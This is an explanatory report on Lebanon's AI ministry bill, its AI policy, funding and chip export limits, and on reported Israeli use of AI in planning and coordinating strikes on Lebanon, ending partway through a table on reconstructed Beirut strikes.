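# Lebanon's AI ministry and AI-assisted strikes on Lebanon

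## What is Lebanon's AI ministry, and why is it not yet a full ministry?

Lebanon's AI ministry is legally one minister and an office. Prime Minister Nawaf Salam created the post of minister of state for technology and artificial intelligence when he formed his government in February 2025, and gave it to Kamal Shehadi, a former head of the country's telecoms regulator. The office calls itself a ministry (MITAI), but parliament has not passed the law that would make it one.

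Salam took office just after a war. Hezbollah, the Iran-backed party and armed group rooted in Lebanon's Shiite community, began firing on Israel in October 2023. Israel escalated sharply in September 2024, and a ceasefire followed that November. Hezbollah was much weaker afterward, but it kept weapons, seats in parliament and influence in the cabinet.

Israel kept striking Hezbollah during the ceasefire. On 2 March 2026, after US and Israeli strikes on Tehran killed Iran's supreme leader, Hezbollah launched missiles and drones at northern Israel. Israel responded with air strikes across Lebanon and a ground advance in the south. By the time a ten-day ceasefire began on 16 April, 2,294 people had been killed and about 1.05 million had fled their homes, according to the UK Home Office bulletin in Free Movement's *Lebanon* (2026). The Home Office estimated that 25% to 35% of the dead were civilians,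 based partly on the Israeli military's own figures for militants killed.

Strikes continued after April. A further truce took effect on 20 June, and six days later Israel and the Lebanese government announced a framework agreement under which Israel would withdraw in exchange for Hezbollah's disarmament. ABC News' *Israeli airstrikes on southern Lebanon kill 11 people* (2026) reports that Hezbollah is not a party to the agreement and refuses to disarm. Israel accuses Lebanon of failing to dismantle Hezbollah's infrastructure, which was a source of tension in the military talks described by Ben Ari (2026) in *Israel, Lebanon hold US-mediated military talks as tensions mount over Hezbollah disarmament*. On 30 November Israeli aircraft hit two places in the south, according to Arab News' *Israeli strikes hit southern Lebanon as drones fly over Beirut* (2026).

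By 5 November, the health ministry had counted 4,390 people killed since 2 March and 8,957 since October 2023, according to Libnanews' *Liban : 4 390 morts depuis mars, selon la Santé* (2026). The second total was only nine higher than the 8,948 that Berjawi and Abushamala reported on 7 September in *19 killed, 24 injured in Israeli attacks on Lebanon* (2026). ABC News reported that about 40 soldiers and three civilians were killed on the Israeli side between March and mid-August.

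### A minister of state and his office

A full Lebanese ministry is established by a law in which parliament sets its remit, departments and permanent posts, and the state budget then pays for them. A minister of state has a seat and a vote in cabinet and an assigned subject, but no such law gives him a ministry, so he has no civil service of his own. Shehadi also runs one full ministry, the Ministry of the Displaced, which dates from the aftermath of the 1975–1990 civil war and does not deal with technology.

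On technology, he works mostly by persuasion. He can draft bills and take them to cabinet, chair consultations, and talk to foreign governments and companies. In August 2026 his office held a second round of consultations with other ministries on a national digital and AI strategy, as MTV Lebanon's *جلسة مشاورات ثانية حول "الجمهورية المتكاملة بالذكاء الاصطناعي"* reported. On 12 November he and President Joseph Aoun discussed the office's projects and its coordination with friendly states, according to MTV Lebanon's *الرئيس عون عرض وشحادة لمشاريع الوزارة*. But the office cannot set binding rules for companies or order another ministry to share its data. It also has no permanent posts to hire into and no secure budget of its own, and a future prime minister could end the portfolio by leaving it empty.

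Lebanon previously had a technology minister with the same legal rank as Shehadi. Adel Afiouni was minister of state for investment and technology in Saad Hariri's government from January 2019. His brief tied technology to attracting investment, and his title did not mention AI. The portfolio lapsed in January 2020, when a new cabinet took over without a technology minister. Salam's cabinet has tried to make the current post outlast whoever holds it by writing it into law.

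Shehadi's office says it has a firmer legal basis than this account suggests. In a statement of 25 July 2026, which Hezbollah's television channel Al-Manar published in full in *شحادة موضحا*, the office argued that the decree approving the ministry's bill also regulates the office's own work. It compared this decree to the one behind OMSAR, the office of the minister of state for administrative development. The argument from the decree looks weak, because a decree that forwards a bill sends it to parliament for a vote, and there would be little reason to vote if the decree had already given the office its powers. The comparison with OMSAR is fairer. OMSAR also exists without a law of parliament and has lasted since the 1990s, so a state ministry can survive for decades if successive governments want to keep it.

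### The bill's passage so far

The cabinet approved the draft law on 9 September 2025. It was the ministers' first meeting since endorsing the army's plan to disarm Hezbollah and other militias, and the agenda included many other items, according to L'Orient Today's *Government approves technology, artificial intelligence ministry creation*. The government then sent the bill to parliament by decree 1286.

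The bill reached the full chamber on 15 July 2026, in a sitting with 44 items on the agenda. Deputies referred it to the joint committees without voting on it, LBCI's *مجلس النواب يحيل مشروع إنشاء وزارة التكنولوجيا على اللجان المشتركة* reported. The joint committees are several parliamentary committees that sit together to examine a bill before the full chamber votes. Ten days later, Shehadi's office played this down in a statement carried by Al-Manar, insisting that there was no broad opposition, only a number of deputies who had asked for the referral.

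A subcommittee then amended the text, with every bloc commenting, according to Shehadi. Two days before the joint committees took the bill up again, Libnanews' *Ministère de l'IA : le projet revient en commission* (2026) noted that the text still did not specify the ministry's powers and resources.

The committees met on 9 November under the deputy speaker, Elias Bou Saab, and dealt with a clarification to a law on old building violations before turning to the ministry bill. Bou Saab said afterwards that deputies had studied the bill thoroughly and should have approved it that day, but that the session lost its quorum before the vote because of a disagreement over the new ministry's powers and those of another ministry, according to MTV Lebanon's *اللجان المشتركة ناقشت مشروعي قانونين*. Shehadi thanked the deputies who had worked on the text and said that those who walked out had chosen to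 take a political position. Neither man named the deputies who left. Enough of them left to stop the vote, which makes the July claim that there was no broad opposition harder to defend.

Shehadi hoped for another joint session before Thursday 12 November, but conceded that the next move was up to the speaker, Nabih Berri. There is no sign that the session took place, and when Shehadi met Aoun on the 12th he still had the title of minister of state. The full chamber sat again on 30 November and passed several laws, including ones on old residential leases, parental benefits and a professional body for speech therapists, before it lost its own quorum. Tayyar's *إليكم القوانين التي أقرّها مجلس النواب* (2026) does not list the ministry. It covers only the main laws, but a new ministry would be an odd omission. The bill would normally still need the joint committees' approval and then a vote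 of the full chamber, and no report of either had come to light by the start of December.

### What the ministry would be able to do

Shehadi described the ministry's tasks when the cabinet approved the bill. The Lebanese bank Credit Libanais published a selection:

- preparing a national strategy to bring technology and AI into the public and private sectors;
- setting up rules and laws that support digital transformation and what the minister calls smart governance;
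- launching a single digital platform for public services;
- creating a body of law to regulate digital technology and AI;
- combating cybercrime, protecting personal data and building trust in digital systems;
- supporting the digital economy through training, jobs and investment.

The minister gave these descriptions in 2025, and the subcommittee has since changed the text, but they still give a fair idea of what is at stake. The list does not include defence. Shehadi can attempt some of this work without a law, and has already done so with the strategy. Regulating AI or enforcing data protection needs legal authority that a minister of state does not have. The single services portal will work only if the ministries that issue permits and keep records agree to hand over their procedures and data.

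### The dispute over whether Lebanon needs it

The cabinet's decision exasperated some people in Lebanon's technology sector. Mohammad Najem, who runs the digital rights organisation SMEX, argued that technology helps a country only once it has basics such as roads, electricity, a functioning airport and public health. He thought the money could do more good elsewhere. Fadi Bizri, head of the coding bootcamp SE Factory, called the ministry "a waste of time and money". Bizri thought Lebanon should have an innovation strategy before a ministry, and reliable internet, the rule of law and some stability before either. Both spoke to L'Orient Today for *The formation of Lebanon's new AI ministry has the tech community divided* in September 2025, during an at least nominal ceasefire. The war of 2026 strengthened the objection, and some critics in L'Orient Today's *Lebanon's AI Ministry* say a country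 in crisis and at war should restore its electricity and basic infrastructure first.

Shehadi replies that institutions are among the basics. He told the technology site TahawulTech that the priority was "building institutions capable of propelling Lebanon into the digital age", meaning legal and financial frameworks, efficient public services, and conditions in which Lebanese talent, especially from the diaspora, would invest. Some people in the sector support him. Nicolas Farhat of the start-up incubator Berytech told L'Orient Today that Lebanon must not lag behind "without a clear reference point" on AI, and hoped the ministry would push for fibre optics and 5G. Chadi Kallab, who teaches information technology at the Lebanese American University, thought the ministry was overdue but wanted it to draw on local expertise instead of buying expertise abroad.

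The electricity argument against this bill is weaker than it sounds, because another minister is responsible for power. L'Orient Today reported that the energy minister, Joe Saddi, briefed the cabinet on the electricity supply and the need for short-term aid from Qatar at the same meeting where it approved the AI ministry. Dropping the AI ministry would help the grid only if it freed a serious amount of money, which is hard to tell because the ministry's resources were still unsettled in November 2026. Bizri's point about sequence is harder to answer. A ministry that writes rules for investors still cannot supply the stability they look for, and Shehadi's hopes for the diaspora depend on that stability.

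Another objection is that coordination is needed but may not require a ministry. L'Orient Today published this argument under the headline "Lebanon does not need an AI Ministry, it needs digital governance". Practice abroad offers some support for it. In 2025 L'Orient Today counted only two countries with a dedicated AI ministry, the United Arab Emirates and Canada, and the Emirati office-holder is himself a minister of state.

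According to the statement in Al-Manar, a ministerial committee under the deputy prime minister, Tarek Mitri, has coordinated the digital transformation of the public sector since March 2025, while each minister remains responsible for his own ministry. The committee covers only the public sector, as does the existing digital strategy, which dates from 2019 and was published in 2022. Shehadi's office considers that strategy out of date, and he wants a new one for the whole country. If the committee does its job, the best argument for a full ministry is the need to handle what the committee does not cover, mainly private companies and the regulation of AI.

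The dispute over powers, rather than any of this, stopped the vote on 9 November. Bou Saab did not name the other ministry, but it is almost certainly the administrative development ministry (OMSAR), whose minister, Fadi Makki, attended the session. In July the daily Al-Akhbar had run an article with a headline about the government's failure to settle the dispute between Shehadi and Makki, and Shehadi's office issued its statement as a rebuttal. The office maintained that the two portfolios complement each other. It said a 2021 decision had made OMSAR responsible for coordinating digital transformation, but the Mitri committee had since taken over that job, so Shehadi could hardly be trying to seize it. On 9 November Shehadi repeated that the powers had been explained and did not conflict.

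That reply is more convincing about the present than about what would happen under the bill. The two offices now have equal standing, as Shehadi's own statement stressed, because neither is backed by a law. If the bill passes, the AI office will become a full ministry with a legal claim to digital transformation and the public services platform, while OMSAR will remain an office that any new cabinet can drop. Deputies who want OMSAR to keep a role therefore have a reason to insist, before they vote, that the bill specify how the two will divide responsibilities. Shehadi's appeal to them on 9 November, that Lebanon needs the ministry whoever heads it, may well be true, but it does not explain that division.

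## What AI rules, money and chips does Lebanon have?

Lebanon has no binding law written specifically for AI. A 2018 data protection law covers some of what AI systems do. The government's AI plans have little visible funding, and the largest potential source, a $150 million World Bank loan, still needs parliament's approval. Exporting the most powerful American AI chips to Lebanon requires a US licence, and US policy is normally to refuse it.

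### Lebanon in the international indices

The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) scores countries on how well they protect human rights as AI spreads. The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa, published the first edition in June 2024. Researchers gathered evidence from 138 countries covering November 2021 to November 2023, according to LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024). In the second year, Lebanon had no president and only a caretaker government.

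The index covers 19 topics in three dimensions: human rights, AI governance, and the capacity to use AI responsibly. On each topic, the researchers looked for evidence under three pillars: government frameworks such as laws and strategies, government actions, and the work of universities, civil society and other non-state actors. The Center then adjusted the results using World Bank and Freedom House data on matters such as the rule of law, corruption and freedom of expression, so the same AI strategy earns less credit in a country with weak institutions.

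Most countries scored very low. Georgia came 60th with 17.83 points out of 100, according to IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia's Results* (2024), so more than half the countries scored below 18. No score or rank for Lebanon turned up for this edition, so its strongest and weakest areas can't be identified here. The Global Center on AI Governance's *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024) names only the top five countries, led by the Netherlands.

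The second edition, published in 2026, would be more useful for judging Shehadi's office because its evidence runs from November 2023 to September 2025, but Lebanon's result did not turn up for that edition either. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* lists the top five countries in each region. China was fifth in Asia with 43.58, so any score for Lebanon must be lower. The average was about 35 worldwide and 27 in the Global South, where 78% of the recorded AI frameworks were non-binding. This edition also distinguishes between having a policy and carrying it out, which matters a good deal for Lebanon.

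There is a figure for Lebanon in the Government AI Readiness Index, which the British consultancy Oxford Insights compiles. In 2025 Lebanon came 113th of 195 countries and 14th of 19 in the Middle East and North Africa, with 34.38 points out of 100, Credit Libanais reported. The regional average was 44.09. The index has 69 indicators in six groups:

| What the index measures | Lebanon's score, 2025 |
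|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 42.00 |
| AI infrastructure | 39.62 |
| Governance | 39.38 |
| Development and diffusion of AI | 35.97 |
| Resilience to social and economic disruption | 25.76 |
| Public sector adoption | 18.65 |

Lebanon did best on designing policy and worst on using AI in the public sector. A year earlier it scored about 46, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq's AI readiness* (2025), but that year's index used 40 indicators in three groups. The drop may come largely from the new method, so it would be a mistake to judge the new minister by it.

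The readiness index measures whether a government can use AI for the public's benefit, while GIRAI measures whether people's rights are safe when it does. The United States ranked first for readiness in 2025 with 87.20 points, but scored only 53.34 in the second edition of GIRAI, behind Brazil and Chile. Lebanon could rise in the readiness ranking by digitising its ministries and still do little to protect its citizens' rights.

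### The laws that apply to AI now

The main law in force is Law 81 of 10 October 2018, on electronic transactions and personal data. Its 136 articles cover electronic documents, signatures and commerce as well as privacy. The part on personal data applies to any AI system that processes identifiable people's names, faces or medical records. Whoever runs the system must collect the data for a legitimate and specific purpose, and people can ask to see their data and have errors corrected.

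Enforcement is weak by design, because Lebanon has no independent data protection authority and the law gives most of the supervision to the Ministry of Economy and Trade. The law also predates today's AI systems and has no rules specific to them, such as a duty to test a system before using it on the public or to label AI-generated images. Ordinary law covers some misuse of AI, such as fraud with a cloned voice.

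Parts of the 2018 law are still not working. The administrative development ministry (OMSAR) has been looking for consultants to map out electronic signatures, draft the legal instrument for them and train staff, according to its *E-Signature Foundations*. Another government tender, *Cybersecurity Legal, Regulatory, and Institutional Framework Assessment and Law Drafting* (2026), is for drafting a cybersecurity law. It attributes part of Lebanon's trouble to "gaps in digital governance, incomplete regulatory activation" and institutions with too little capacity to put digital systems into operation.

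A privacy bill is further along, though it is still only a proposal. Neemat Frem, a member of parliament, registered it in January 2026 to protect private life in physical and digital spaces. On 16 November, the head of parliament's human rights committee sent it to the National Human Rights Commission, a state body that advises on legislation, and the commission published its opinion eight days later. A stronger privacy law would probably do more to regulate AI in Lebanon than any of the strategies described below, because it could bind both companies and ministries.

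### The strategies and the Oracle agreement

Shehadi's first plan, LEAP ("Launch, Apply, Advance, and Promote"), appeared in 2025 and aimed to make Lebanon a regional AI hub within five years. Shehadi wanted AI to make public services faster and more accurate. L'Orient Today's *Could Lebanon become a regional hub for artificial intelligence?* pointed to three difficulties: power cuts, poor internet connections, and public services that the state had not yet digitised.

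Abu Salem and Saade (2025) developed a fuller critique in *Towards a Socio-technical and Responsible AI Transformation in Lebanon*, a working paper from the American University of Beirut, though they meant it to complement LEAP rather than oppose it. The paper called Lebanon a "data desert", a place without enough good data to build reliable systems. They argued that people in collapsing states often treat AI as "a miraculous shortcut" around institutional work, deep reform and long-term spending on education, but that no technology can replace the institutions and shared effort it depends on.

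The paper also recommends that AI models for Lebanon be able to work with small datasets and report how uncertain their answers are. Where the state cannot afford to install and maintain sensor networks, it suggests that residents could collect and check data themselves. This is cheap and uses local knowledge, which suits tasks such as reporting polluted rivers. It seems unlikely to work for everything, though, since volunteers cannot put a ministry's paper archive in order. The readiness scores fit the paper's larger point well, as Lebanon scores far higher for its ability to make policy than for its public sector's use of AI.

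By August 2026, the office had moved on to a broader strategy called the "AI-Native Republic", which Abdelkader Lamaa of the company XD AI presented to ministers. Its goals are capable people, a stronger economy, a better life and effective government. It proposes a national AI fund, AI zones, national data centres, shared digital infrastructure called the "Lebanon Stack", and measures to promote AI exports. A body called LEDAIA would lead the work.

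MTV Lebanon reported that the ministers also discussed what would have to be in place first, including telecoms, energy, basic laws, data infrastructure and suitable central bank rules. Critics of the AI ministry drew up a very similar list. The work was still at an early stage, as the consultation was partly meant to find out what each ministry could realistically do.

The strategy runs to 2032. In late November, Libnanews' *IA au Liban* (2026) described a roadmap covering data, public services and training, along with a programme with Oracle, the American software and cloud company, that aims to train 50,000 people, nearly 1% of Lebanon's population. However, short courses could easily meet that target, and meeting it would not mean that the trainees found work or stayed in the country.

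Oracle is also a sensitive choice of partner because it has run a cloud data centre in Jerusalem since 2021, while Lebanon is formally at war with Israel and bans dealings with it. Training by itself does not put Lebanese records on Oracle's servers, so the security objection to the agreement is weaker than it would be to a hosting contract. There is also a commercial objection that officials who learn on Oracle's products may later prefer to buy them, which could leave the state dependent on a supplier it never chose in an open competition.

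The table below separates promises from money and results, including those of the World Bank project.

| Plan | Announced | Funding | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | A regional AI hub within five years | No dedicated budget found | No measured results found |
| AI-Native Republic | AI fund, AI zones, data centres, "Lebanon Stack" | A fund proposed, but no sum found | Two consultations with ministers in August 2026 |
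| Oracle programme | 50,000 people trained | No cost or funder found | No count of people trained found |
| World Bank project | Digital identity, data exchange, a single services portal | $150 million loan signed but not approved by parliament; a separate preparation grant received | Tenders for preparatory legal work |

### The World Bank loan

The World Bank announced its support for the Lebanon Digital Acceleration Project in January 2026. The finance minister, Yassin Jaber, signed the $150 million agreement on 10 August, with both Shehadi and the administrative development minister, Fadi Makki, present. L'Orient Today's *What does the $150 million World Bank loan signed Monday involve?* (2026) lists what the money is for:

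- secure hosting for government data, and stronger cybersecurity;
- platforms through which public bodies can exchange data;
- digital identity and electronic signatures;
- a single online portal for public services;
- digital skills and updated laws.

AI is a small part of the project. According to OMSAR, the project is meant to make AI adoption easier, mainly by building the systems that AI would need. Building those systems first is probably right, because Lebanon's offices still run largely on paper and an AI assistant for permits is of little use without digital permit records.

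OMSAR, rather than Shehadi's office, would manage the money. It will carry out the project "in close collaboration with other key ministries", including Shehadi's office and the interior, industry and justice ministries, according to OMSAR's *Environmental and Social Commitment Plan* (2025). Unless parliament settles the dispute over the AI ministry's powers, one office could have legal power over the services portal while another has the budget.

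Biometric Update's *Lebanon obtains World Bank funding to boost delivery of digital public services* reported that Makki wanted parliament to approve the loan quickly after the World Bank did. On 19 November parliament's information technology committee, chaired by Tony Frangieh, heard the project's director explain it and debated how to manage the money. The committee passed the loan to the joint committees without approving it, MTV Lebanon reported. The AI ministry bill is stuck in the same committees.

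Approval would not guarantee that the money is spent. On 2 December Fadi Alameh, who chairs the foreign affairs committee, said that Lebanon had about $1.9 billion in World Bank loans and had spent only 30% of it, although most of the loans expire at the end of the year. Deputies asked for more auditing and an inventory of existing projects, according to MTV Lebanon. Closer checks protect public money but can also slow spending further.

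OMSAR has already received the preparation grant, which is separate from the loan. The grant pays for the groundwork on electronic signatures and cybersecurity law described above, so some legal reform can go ahead while parliament debates.

The loan also increases the risk to personal data. A data exchange platform lets ministries check each other's records, which saves citizens from carrying documents between offices, but a single breach or abuse can then expose much more about each person. Under the 2018 law, a ministry supervises most data processing, so the state would largely be checking itself. The risk is greater still because Lebanon is at war and Israel has reportedly had access to Lebanese databases.

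The National Human Rights Commission's *Advisory Opinion on the Loan Agreement to Accelerate Digital Transformation in Lebanon* (2026) covers the draft law approving the loan. It was published on 14 November, five days before the committee met. We could not establish what the commission asks for on personal data, and its advice does not bind deputies. Parliament could still hold back the digital identity and data exchange systems until an independent authority exists to oversee them. That would delay the most useful parts of the project, but conditions are much easier to set before the databases are connected than afterwards.

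### US controls on AI chips

Lebanon would need advanced chips to train or run large AI models in its own data centres. American companies design most of these chips, and the United States controls their export.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which in effect sorted the world into three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 close allies, which could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. Tier 2 was most other countries, which faced licensing and quantity limits. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, the department's list of places under a US arms embargo. The department would deny licences for Tier 3 by default.

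Lebanon fell into Tier 3 because it is in Country Group D:5. It is in that group because of an arms embargo unrelated to AI. After the 2006 war, UN Security Council Resolution 1701 barred arms supplies to anyone in Lebanon without the consent of the government or the UN peacekeeping force. The measure was aimed mainly at Hezbollah, and the United States has long equipped the Lebanese army. But the chip rule used the list unchanged, so a university in Beirut faced much the same restrictions as a buyer in any other embargoed country.

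The tiers never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. This helped Tier 2 countries far more than Lebanon, because controls from October 2023 already required a licence, with a presumption of denial, to send advanced AI chips to Lebanon and other countries in group D:5. Those controls also cover companies headquartered in such countries, wherever they operate, so a Lebanese firm could not avoid them by putting its servers in Dubai.

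The 2023 requirement was still in place in January 2026, when Washington relaxed its licensing policy for certain chips going to China but not for Lebanon. No later exemption for Lebanon was found, but US chip policy has changed often, so a buyer would need to check the current regulations.

The controls rely on a measure called total processing performance. To calculate it, one multiplies the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's B200, a widely used data-centre chip, can perform about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

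4,500 × 8 = 36,000

The main threshold is 4,800, and the B200 scores 7.5 times that. Nvidia's older H100 scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit. A chip scoring as low as 1,600 can also fall under the strictest control if its performance is high enough for its area. Anyone building a modern AI data centre in Lebanon would therefore almost certainly need US licences.

No source found shows that these controls have stopped a Lebanese project. That may be because nobody has got far enough to apply for a licence, or because companies don't announce refusals. For now, unreliable electricity and a lack of money look like tighter limits than the chip rules. Most Lebanese companies can rent computing power from cloud providers abroad, since the controls apply mainly to shipping hardware. US rules do restrict some uses of rented computing power, such as training models for military intelligence.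 The licence requirement would matter much more if the government tried to build the AI zones and national data centres in its new strategy. It would then need US permission for the hardware, or have to use weaker chips or non-US suppliers.

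## How has AI been used in Israeli strikes on Lebanon?

Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), has confirmed that AI helps it plan and coordinate air strikes in Lebanon and find missile launchers there. Leaked documents and military sources describe AI that analyses video from drones and cameras. There is much less evidence about whether AI picks out people to kill. Experts have explained how such a system could work, but no source found for this report shows what part software played in choosing any particular person in Lebanon as a target.

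Before a strike on a person, the military collects data, links it to that person and judges whether they are a target. Officers then approve and plan the strike, and assess the damage afterwards. AI could help at any of these steps.

### Collecting data and linking it to people

The strongest evidence on collection concerns drone video. In June 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported on leaked IDF documents about drones, which the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat summarised. According to the documents, the drone fleet had become a main source of targets in Gaza and Lebanon. An on-board computer called Server in the Sky identifies and classifies targets in the footage. In Haaretz's words, quoted by The Canary (2026), it also decides "whether to track them or pass them on" to headquarters, pilots or troops. If cloud blocks one drone's view, the computer transfers tracking to another drone.

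A separate set of ten cameras lets one drone film about 80 square kilometres at once, and operators can rewind the footage to see where fire came from. The IDF also linked Server in the Sky to a system for intercepting hostile aircraft from Syria and Lebanon. It is less clear how often the computer has picked out targets on the ground in Lebanon.

On the ground, similar software analyses camera feeds from across the Lebanese sector, recognises people and objects, and raises alerts, according to military sources cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Deploys AI Agents Across Multiple Fronts*. The article draws on Haaretz and another Israeli newspaper.

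The evidence about phones and databases comes from individuals rather than the IDF. In *Inside Israel's AI targeting system*, a Los Angeles Times report, Bulos quotes an anonymous AI specialist who worked with defence firms until he raised concerns about the use of such systems in Gaza. He described a flow of data on phone locations, SIM card changes, app use and social media activity, and sometimes bank records and face recognition. Drones can also carry devices that imitate a phone mast, so that nearby phones connect to them.

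Mounir Shehadeh, a retired general who was the Lebanese government's coordinator with the UN peacekeepers, told Bulos that much of Lebanon's data infrastructure, including databases of mobile subscribers and vehicle registrations, had been open to Israel for two decades. (He is not Kamal Shehadi, the technology minister.) Shehadeh's old job makes the claim worth taking seriously, but no documents or independent confirmation turned up. If he is right, Israel could easily match a phone number or number plate to a name.

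The specialist said platforms such as Maven, made by the American data company Palantir, then standardise the records and link those from several devices and accounts to one identity. Palantir has spoken openly about working with the Israeli military, but that does not establish that Maven handles data from Lebanon.

All this takes a lot of computing power, and the IDF has rented some of it. An Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025) reported that by July 2024 the IDF was storing more than 13.6 petabytes on Microsoft's servers, about twice as much as before the war. Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* reported that Microsoft cut ties with Israel's signals intelligence unit in September 2025, but that a senior officer said other large international companies were still helping the IDF with AI.

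### Choosing a target

In Bulos's account, the software compares a person's movements and contacts with those of known fighters, looks for breaks in routine, and then builds a threat profile. In 2023, before the current wars began, an IDF colonel talking about AI in combat generally said such a system could do in seconds what had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks.

Israeli officials have been more open about using AI against Iran. They described a new, classified AI platform that searches hacked street cameras, payment systems and other data for clues to leaders' movements, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). They did not say it was used in Lebanon.

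The best-known Israeli targeting systems, Lavender and the Gospel, come from the war in Gaza. According to Fortune (2024), the magazines +972 and Local Call reported in April 2024 that the IDF used Lavender to identify people for assassination. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, can select targets for air strikes far faster than people could, and an Israeli intelligence source quoted by Common Dreams said the system had put the emphasis "on quantity and not quality". None of the sources reviewed reports that either system was used in Lebanon. The IDF says that during the Gaza war it developed the data infrastructure it now uses in Lebanon. It may therefore have carried over some of the same methods, though this is an inference.

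### The killing of Ahmad Turmus

Ahmad Turmus, 62, was a liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of Talloosah, a village less than three miles from the Israeli border. His family told Bulos he was a former fighter who now had an administrative role. During the ceasefire, he worked with repair and civil defence crews to get the village running again. Israel said he was working on "military and financial matters" to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure.

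On 15 February 2026, Turmus turned off his smartphone. The next day he left it at home while he went to a municipal meeting in a nearby village. Soon after he came back and turned the phone back on, an Israeli officer called him and asked whether he wanted to die alone or with those around him. He answered "Alone", refused his family's pleas to escape in disguise, and drove off. Two missiles hit his car less than 30 seconds later.

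Turmus could have drawn attention because he lived in a village that supported Hezbollah, one of his sons had been a fighter killed in early 2024, and another had been injured in Israel's pager attacks. Bulos writes that an algorithm eventually picked him, but also that it is unclear what moved him from surveillance to the kill list. Israel acknowledged targeting Turmus, but no source reports it saying that AI had selected him. The timing of the call suggests that his phone helped to locate him, though a drone had also been circling overhead that day. Even if the phone did help, an analyst who already knew his Hezbollah role would not have needed an algorithm to decide to kill him.

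### Human approval

A senior IDF officer told Israeli reporters that the military does not let AI make autonomous decisions, particularly in life-and-death situations, according to Calcalist's *From drones to warnings*. Responding to the leaked drone documents, the IDF said that it used AI only as an aid and that every strike required an individual human assessment under international law.

Even if that is true of every strike, a signature does not show how carefully the officer checked the target. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that approval means little when a system produces thousands of targets and officers approve them in seconds. Common Dreams quotes a post by the journalist Jacob Ward that puts the approval time in Gaza at 20 seconds. A Washington Post investigation, carried by The New Zealand Herald, found that some senior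 Israeli officers had argued for years about the quality of AI-gathered intelligence and whether anyone examined the software's recommendations closely enough.

This evidence is about Gaza. No figure was found for how long officers spend on a strike in Lebanon, so neither the IDF's assurance nor the critics' suspicion can be tested there.

### Planning strikes and assessing damage

The IDF has said far more about using AI to plan strikes. In December 2025 it formed an AI division called Bina from several software and computing units. Calcalist reported that the division supplies defence and combat management systems for operations against Hezbollah. During the 2026 war with Iran, a senior officer told Ynet that AI was helping the air force plan and coordinate strikes in Iran and Lebanon. He said strikes on this scale would have been impossible without automated tools that can synchronise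 hundreds of actions at once.

Another official told Haaretz that a wider system, the "Operational Data and AI Factory", was fully operational in both countries, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. It combines sensor readings, video, text and audio into one picture of the battlefield. Haaretz learned that it also processes strike plans and targets, which confirmed that the IDF uses it for attack as well as defense.

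Officials have named several programs that the IDF uses in Lebanon:

- Tashan detects launches and works out where they came from, so that the air force can strike the launcher.
- Rom uses sensors and radar to detect hostile drones and warn troops.
- Gantt-IT manages the timing of operations, for example to prevent an air strike on a place where Israeli troops are present.
- Maestro shows commanders in different branches the same live picture.

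Tashan is the clearest case of AI leading to a strike in Lebanon. The IDF lists it among its defensive systems, but it also enables "targeting in Lebanon and Iran", according to Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*. It locates rocket launches, which is a narrower task than judging people because a launch is a physical event with a location. It could still point to the wrong place, or to a launcher with civilians beside it.

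A better-known planning program, Lochem, matches targets with available aircraft, bombs and fuel. Col. Rotem Bashi, who commands the Matzpen software unit, told The Jerusalem Post that it handled all the planning for attacks on Iran. The accounts of Lochem do not specifically describe its use in Lebanon. Ynet reported "more than 15,000 targets in 15 days" during the war but did not say how many were in Lebanon.

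Bashi also told Ynet that AI tools support battle damage assessment, in which analysts check what a strike hit and whether to strike again. He was speaking of strikes in general. It is not known whether these tools count dead civilians or only destroyed targets.

In September 2026, the IDF announced a new branch for unmanned systems and AI, due to start work by early December. Its robots will operate alongside soldiers or carry out missions independently, according to *Robotics wars* (Swan, 2026).

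### The strikes of 8 April 2026

On 8 April Israel hit about 100 sites in Beirut, the Bekaa Valley and southern Lebanon almost at once. A Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima said the strikes took 90 seconds, while New Lines' *Israel Called Its Beirut Strikes Precise. We Reconstructed Five of Them* said they took ten minutes and used about 160 munitions. Israel gave no specific warning.

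Lebanese authorities said that at least 357 people died, and the health ministry counted more than 130 women and children among the dead. Israel said it had killed about 250 Hezbollah operatives but named only a handful. If the Lebanese numbers are right, fewer than 230 of the dead were men, so Israel's total would have to include every man killed and some of the women or children. The Lebanese count may have missed some of the dead, but Israel has not published a list that would resolve the discrepancy.

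Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian casualties, found preliminary evidence of civilian harm at at least 40 of the sites. The Alma Center, an Israeli research centre, defends the operation in *Analysis of the Strike on April 8 Against Hezbollah Targets*. It estimates that at least two-thirds of those harmed were operatives, says that lawyers are closely involved in approving IDF targets, and argues that a warning would have let the commanders escape. Israeli officials conceded that the strikes had killed uninvolved civilians.

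Residents said two dozen people died in one building that collapsed in Ain al-Mraiseh, on Beirut's seafront. Israel said it did not know of a strike at that location. Alma lists the same neighbourhood among the places where Israel hit apartments used by Hezbollah commanders.

No source found for this report says AI chose the targets that day. According to the Wall Street Journal, intelligence operatives had spent weeks tracking Hezbollah's commanders to new hide-outs, and Israel waited until enough of them were in position. But AI probably helped plan the strikes, because the IDF says it needs its software for the kind of coordination involved in hitting 100 sites together.

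### What damage to a building can show

New Lines investigated five earlier strikes in and around Beirut, all aimed at individuals. Its reporters located each building from photographs, videos and satellite images, identified where munitions had entered, visited sites and interviewed residents. In one case they matched photographs from an old sale listing to the ruined facade to work out which bedroom a boy had died in. They also consulted a former Pentagon targeting expert, a bomb disposal technician and a law professor.

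| Strike | Main damage | People killed |
|---|---|---|
| Mar Takla, 23 March | One room | Mohammad Ali Kourani, whom Israel called an operative of Iran's Quds Force |
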